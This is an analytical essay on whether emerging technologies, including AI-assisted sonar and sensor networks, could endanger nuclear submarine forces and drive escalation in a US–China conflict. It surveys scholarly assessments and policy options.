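The political scientist Matthew Kroenig agrees that politics matters more than technology but draws a more partisan lesson. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), he argues that scholars have treated nuclear powers as interchangeable and overlooked the importance of which states hold the new technology. He expects the United States and its allies to use any advantage to deter attacks because they want to preserve the existing international order. Russia and China want to change that order, and he thinks they might use an advantage to attack a neighbor, starting a regional war that could turn nuclear. He notes that Moscow initiated 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. He advises the United States and its allies to stay ahead in new technology and keep it from their rivals.

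This is a reasonable argument about who is likely to start a war, but it is much weaker on how a war escalates once it has begun, which is Talmadge's subject. The Maritime Strategy was a plan for a defensive war on behalf of an alliance that wanted to preserve the status quo, yet it called for sinking Soviet SSBNs. Soviet leaders losing their second-strike force would have been little reassured that the United States had not started the war.

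Kroenig also attacks the "use or lose" argument that Brooks had rejected for submarines. He calls it a false dilemma because leaders have other options, and using the weapons would be the riskiest. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that they would launch a full-scale nuclear strike, but it does not show that they would reject the limited warning shot that Posen feared. Kroenig also allows that greater power can produce greater ambition. If so, technology can change what a state wants as well as what it can do, and it could do so even for a state that defends the existing order.

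### Risks that leaders create on purpose

In the Stanford talk, given on 2 March 2023, Talmadge repeated that new technologies could contribute to escalation but had rarely been its main driver. She added that where the two were linked, it was usually because policymakers had deliberately engineered the link, not because of mistakes or accidents. She called these findings preliminary. The book on nuclear escalation that she is writing with Brendan Rittenhouse Green was still a draft in December 2025, according to her curriculum vitae (Talmadge 2025).

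MC 48 fits the newer claim well. NATO wanted to deter a conventional attack by making Moscow expect a nuclear response. A commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington research organization, similarly notes that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorization. That supports the claim only indirectly, since a government can authorize a war and still be surprised by how it escalates.

The SSBN hunt shows that a deliberately created risk can still lead to unintended escalation. If Moscow had responded to the Navy's pressure with a nuclear warning shot instead of seeking terms, the Navy's deliberate pressure would have caused an escalation it did not intend. Talmadge's emphasis on deliberate choices is therefore compatible with Posen's fear of unintended results, and she shares his interest in the problem. She told Dizikes, in *Studying war in the new nuclear age*, that she was especially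 interested in cases where "the conduct of a conventional war actually raises specific nuclear escalation risks."

If leaders usually build these risks into their plans, they can also remove them, for example by ordering attack submarines to stay away from an enemy's SSBNs. But the enemy can't read that order, so a careful government will prepare for whatever it sees or guesses the submarines are able to do.

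## Could AI-enabled sensing endanger today's second-strike forces?

Russian and Chinese submarines have become quieter since the 1980s, and some analysts expect AI to restore the advantage that American anti-submarine forces had then. Most of the technical evidence suggests that AI will help only modestly in finding hidden nuclear forces. The political danger that a government would choose to threaten such forces in a conventional war is more immediate, because the United States already has weapons and sensors that could threaten some Chinese nuclear forces in a war over Taiwan.

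### How AI could help find a submarine

A passive sonar picks up a submarine's faint, fairly steady sounds mixed with the noise of merchant ships, waves and animals. Conventional software searches the recording for tones that stand out from the background. A neural network instead learns from labelled recordings which patterns tend to come from submarines, and it may recognize a combination of weak tones that no engineer wrote a rule for. It gives each stretch of sound a score, and operators decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm.

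Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that this decision is difficult because a search involves thousands or even millions of such tests an hour. A system that ran a million tests an hour and mistook noise for a submarine once in every 100,000 would raise ten false alarms an hour. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real submarines. AI can improve this trade-off but not eliminate it, by picking out fainter sounds at the same false-alarm rate.

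AI could also help combine sensors. Two listening posts far apart can locate a submarine where their bearings cross, and a radar or magnetic reading might confirm the contact. Tracking software then joins successive contacts into an estimate of the submarine's course. Between contacts, the area where the submarine might be keeps growing. The software can also join false alarms into convincing false tracks. Above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. Pooling raw recordings works better than pooling contact reports, but it requires sending far more data over links that an enemy can jam or cut.

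Published neural networks perform best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics. Their performance still declines as the submarine's sound becomes fainter relative to background noise, which is a serious weakness against an SSBN. Stefanick found no comprehensive analysis of how well they perform in changing conditions. Noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

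### Sanchez's survey of the technologies

Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, examined whether new technology could expose SSBNs to a disarming strike, an attack that destroys a country's ability to retaliate. *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, the abstract of a seminar on an earlier version of the work, describes his method. He surveyed the sensing technologies that analysts mention most often and made order-of-magnitude estimates of what each could do. Such estimates are rough, but they can show whether a technology falls slightly or hopelessly short of what submarine hunters need.

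He considered quantum sensors, advanced acoustic sensors, space-based sensors, lasers that scan the water (LiDAR) and AI. He concluded that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors would add little because they don't address what currently limits detection. Space-based sensors and LiDAR would need technical advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future.

A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, and Stefanick estimates that a sensor can detect it from about one kilometer away. To reach the six kilometers that some people claim for quantum magnetometers, a sensor would have to detect a signal 216 times weaker (6³). Decoys could also easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

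Only AI applied to passive sonar passed the test. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, judges even these advances "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to SSBNs is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

This finding is uncertain because his judgment about AI relies on unclassified results, and navies have strong reasons to keep their best results secret. AI is also improving quickly, so this part of his forecast is the most likely to become outdated. The physical limits are more durable, since no algorithm can recover information that a recording doesn't contain.

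The other reason is that the reassurance applies to forces that are already hard to find. A summary of Sanchez's article from Harvard's Belfer Center refers to "currently survivable SSBN forces", which may not include China's. Talmadge called China's submarine deterrent rudimentary and vulnerable to American ASW in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (2021), testimony to a US congressional commission. But a retired US Navy intelligence officer, whom Stefanick quotes, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese SSBNs were not loud enough for the Navy to be highly certain of finding them once a crisis had begun.

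### The case for transparent oceans

Other analysts expect large numbers of cheap machines to track SSBNs that a few expensive submarines could not. An article from City St George's, a university in London, describes networks of increasingly intelligent uncrewed vessels working with radar satellites that search the sea surface for faint ripples and temperature changes. Asia Times reports a forecast by the engineer David Stupples that such systems could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels to find SSBNs and follow them on patrol. It concedes that sending data in real time from deep water remains "a distant aspiration".

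In *Transparent Oceans?*, a panel at the Australian National University looked further ahead, at broad areas of future science up to the 2050s, because the next generation of nuclear-armed submarines will be in service by then. As quoted in *See-through seas*, the panel concluded in 2020 that the oceans were "at least likely" to become transparent by the 2050s in most circumstances. It differed from Sanchez partly because he asked what particular sensors could plausibly do, while the panel allowed for discoveries that nobody can yet describe. The panel's approach is less likely to overlook a surprise, but it gives a government much less guidance about what to prepare for.

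China is building something like the network that these forecasts describe. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* reports plans for a five-layer system that would track submarines continuously across several seas. Chinese articles have claimed that such a system could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5%. In comments reported by Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute point out that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the sounds of particular submarines. In testimony on China's undersea programs, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) called his own conclusions tentative because so little public information exists.

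Sonar may also become less effective as the ocean warms. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) used acoustic simulations to show that warming water shortens sonar detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

### Searching protected waters

Stefanick used a simple calculation to test whether swarms of small uncrewed vehicles could track SSBNs. The vehicles lack the endurance to follow an SSBN for a whole patrol, so each would have to hand over to another nearby. If they could signal over 10 kilometers, covering 10 million square kilometers of American patrol areas would take about 100,000 of them, plus replacements for those in transit or under repair. Better batteries would not reduce that number much, because it depends on how far the vehicles can communicate without being detected. Even 10 kilometers is optimistic, since an SSBN would probably hear a signal loud enough to travel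 that far.

Russian and Chinese SSBNs patrol much smaller areas, so he also modeled an American search of a bastion. In the model, five SSBNs patrol 3 million square kilometers, each in its own zone of 600,000. The United States knows where the zones are and sends ten SSNs, two to each zone. Each SSN moves at 10 kilometers an hour, detects any SSBN within 10 kilometers, has no false alarms, and meets no resistance.

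The two SSNs in a zone together sweep about 9,600 square kilometers a day. They would need 63 days to cover the zone and be sure of finding a stationary SSBN. A moving SSBN can enter water they have already searched, so a 95% chance of finding it takes about 180 days. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five SSBNs is only about 10%. Each SSBN therefore has roughly a 1.6% chance of being detected per day, far below the 10% daily loss rate in the earlier invented example of how losses add up.

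A real search would probably go more slowly, because the defender can use mines, decoys, aircraft and active sonar. It can also search for the SSNs hunting its SSBNs. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely to detect an SSN as the SSN is to detect an SSBN over the same period, the SSN has a 75% chance of being found before it finds the SSBN. AI may strengthen this advantage, since fixed sensors near home can record the same waters for years and provide much better training data than a visiting submarine could collect. Stefanick therefore expects new technology to protect SSBNs more than it threatens them over the next 20 years.

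SSNs could avoid this search by following SSBNs out of port before fighting began, as Posen feared in the 1980s. Stefanick considers this the most plausible way to run such a campaign, although it would tie up many SSNs, and the defender could detect and harass them.

### Why a small improvement could still matter

In the invented example, a 10% daily loss rate left about 2.3 of ten SSBNs after 14 days. If better sonar processing raised the rate to 12%, it would leave about 1.7 (10 × 0.88^14). The chance of losing all ten would more than double, from about 7% to about 16%.

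The effect is smaller at the lower detection rate in Stefanick's model. If AI extended the range of each SSN's sonar by a fifth, from 10 to 12 kilometers, the daily rate would rise from 1.6% to about 1.9%. The chance of finding all five SSBNs within 60 days would rise from about 10% to about 15%, so the SSNs would still probably miss at least one.

Incremental gains in sensing are most dangerous to a small force that is already losing submarines quickly. They matter much less to a force that can hide well, and hardly at all in a war that ends within days. The government losing submarines would also not know the true loss rate. If it lost contact with three, it might suspect a breakthrough in detection when the enemy had just been lucky.

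### Would a conventional war endanger China's nuclear forces?

In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Talmadge (2017) asked whether a conventional war with the United States could push China into using nuclear weapons. Building on Posen's work, she examined conventional counterforce (non-nuclear attacks that destroy or endanger an enemy's nuclear forces) in a war over Taiwan. The study concerns ordinary military operations and does not depend on any advance in AI.

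Leveringhaus (2017), reviewing the study in *Article Review 85*, explains that Talmadge divides the targets that matter into nuclear weapons, the missiles and submarines that deliver them, the conventional forces that protect both, and the communications and sensors that support them. An attacker could therefore weaken a nuclear force considerably without hitting any warheads.

Talmadge's 2021 testimony gives examples of how conventional operations could threaten China's nuclear forces. China uses the same onshore very-low-frequency radio transmitters to reach its attack submarines and its ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). The United States would want to destroy the transmitters to disrupt the attack submarines, but this would also cut Chinese leaders off from their SSBNs. American forces would probably sink Chinese attack submarines to protect their own ships, leaving the SSBNs without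 escorts. Strikes on air defenses would open routes for a later attack on nuclear forces. The DF-26, a missile that can reach Guam, reportedly allows crews to switch quickly between conventional and nuclear warheads, so any attack on its launchers would reduce China's nuclear capability.

These losses would not disarm China. According to Leveringhaus, Talmadge found that the heaviest American operations were unlikely to threaten China's intercontinental missiles directly, because China bases them far inland and has backup systems for commanding them. Chinese leaders might still fear that those missiles would be attacked next. American attacks on Chinese radars and communications would leave them with poor information just when they had to judge American intentions. Talmadge thinks they might then see a limited nuclear strike as a way to end the war. They could hit the air bases that most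 threatened their arsenal, or explode a weapon over the sea as a warning.

Talmadge's historical evidence is the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders at first dismissed Soviet nuclear threats, then became convinced three times that an attack was imminent, and put their small nuclear force on alert. Moscow never meant to attack. Leveringhaus doubts that this is a good guide to the present, since China was then emerging from the worst of the Cultural Revolution and historians have not fully explored the archives. Leveringhaus also points out that Talmadge calls perceptions decisive but relies on older writings by scholars and officers, which reveal little about what China's current leaders think. The account of how Beijing would react is the weakest part of the study, much weaker than the account of what American operations would damage.

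Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded US forces in the Pacific, objected that the threshold for nuclear use in such a war was very high, and wrote in his reply, Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), that the chances of nuclear use remained very small. Talmadge also calls the risk "still very low in absolute terms" but growing. She acknowledges that China may care little about its SSBNs if it already regards them as vulnerable, and that Chinese experts often deny that their country would use nuclear weapons in the limited way she describes.

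Better sensors could worsen the problem Talmadge identified, even if the United States never ordered an attack on an SSBN. Sonar that finds attack submarines more easily will also find more SSBNs. In a Carnegie Endowment (2018) study, Tong Zhao warns that China may mistake a hunt for its attack submarines for a hunt for its SSBNs. Zhao also warns that using conventional forces to guard a bastion in the South China Sea would make clashes more likely.

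### Extending the argument to AI

Johnson (2021) makes the connection to AI explicit. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, he uses Cold War thinking about inadvertent escalation to ask whether AI-enabled weapons raise the risk. According to the abstract, he examines the three features of war that Posen used (the security dilemma, the fog of war and military doctrine) and concentrates on their psychological side. In its review of his later book, *AI and the Bomb*, the Arms Control Association describes his "AI-security dilemma" as more volatile and unpredictable than earlier versions, and notes his concern that a third party could use AI to start a nuclear war between two states.

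AI could worsen the security dilemma by making military improvements harder to observe. For example, a government can count an enemy's new submarines as they leave the shipyard, but it can't see a software update that lets existing ones detect other submarines from farther away, so it may assume the worst. This mechanism is plausible, but neither it nor Johnson's model shows how large the added risk would be.

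In their introduction to a 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on the subject, Trinkunas and Lin suggest that AI-enabled surveillance, autonomous vehicles and very fast missiles could together put even SSBNs and mobile land-based missiles at "some additional risk". An attacker might also believe that its enemy would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin expect threatened governments to consider launching on warning of an attack or giving field commanders advance permission to fire, either of which would make a mistake more dangerous. Talmadge thought China was very unlikely to give its SSBN captains full authority to launch, but the pressure to do so would grow if China expected to lose contact with them.

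AI could also give leaders bad advice. Trinkunas and Lin note that developers have very few real nuclear crises from which to train a system, and that enemies will try to corrupt its data. In a case study of AI in Russian nuclear decision-making, Zatsepina (2026) argues that speed, opacity and biased algorithms undermine the assumption that fear of destruction makes leaders cautious, and that nuclear powers' different ideas of deterrence could lead them to misread one another.

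Trinkunas and Lin think AI could also help during a crisis by picking out reliable signals, and they observe that emerging technologies have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation in Ukraine. The roundtable's contributors are still pessimistic about the short to medium term. Talmadge's general finding is that technology is rarely sufficient for escalation. The contributors give it a larger role, though they agree that much depends on how leaders react to it.

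### Choices for governments

The China specialist David Logan, whom Stefanick quotes, suggests limiting ASW against Chinese SSBNs and the forces that support them in a war. The United States might lose little by leaving the SSBNs alone. It had 50 SSNs in 2022, about half of them in the Pacific, so the ten in Stefanick's search would be about 40% of the Pacific force. The Navy would need those ten to defend Taiwan and protect its carriers. Sparing the shared radio transmitters would hurt the United States more, because China could keep sending orders to submarines that were attacking American ships.

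Talmadge (2019) explains why some Americans want damage limitation, the ability to reduce the harm from a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons or intercepting them. They hope it will deter China from starting a conflict. But it also gives China a reason to fear a first strike, and Talmadge expects China to keep making its arsenal more survivable. In 2021, she advised American policymakers to acknowledge this trade-off at least to themselves, to set up reliable channels for talking to Chinese leaders and officers in a crisis, and to seek talks that covered cyber and space technologies as well as nuclear weapons. Adding AI-enabled sensing to those talks would extend her proposal, but any agreement on it would be hard to verify, since inspectors would have to examine some of a navy's most secret software.

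A country could instead use AI mainly to protect its own SSBNs, as Stefanick's analysis would support. Fixed sensors in home waters pose little threat to an enemy's SSBNs in a distant ocean. But a Chinese network that protected SSBNs would also endanger American SSNs, and Horowitz warns that greater Chinese undersea capacity would make it much harder to deter an attack on Taiwan.

Posen advises civilian leaders to read the war plans, but that may not be enough if, as Talmadge argues, those leaders often create escalation risks on purpose. They sometimes reason, she told Dizikes, that an enemy who expects to be "backed into a nuclear corner" might decide not to start a war. Officials who accepted a risk to deter a war are poorly placed to judge whether it is still worth running once deterrence has failed. Someone outside the group that approved the plan, perhaps a legislative committee with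 access to the secret details, should therefore also review it. The review should cover more than orders to attack SSBNs, because in Talmadge's China scenario, strikes on a few radio transmitters could cut off the whole submarine force without sinking a submarine.
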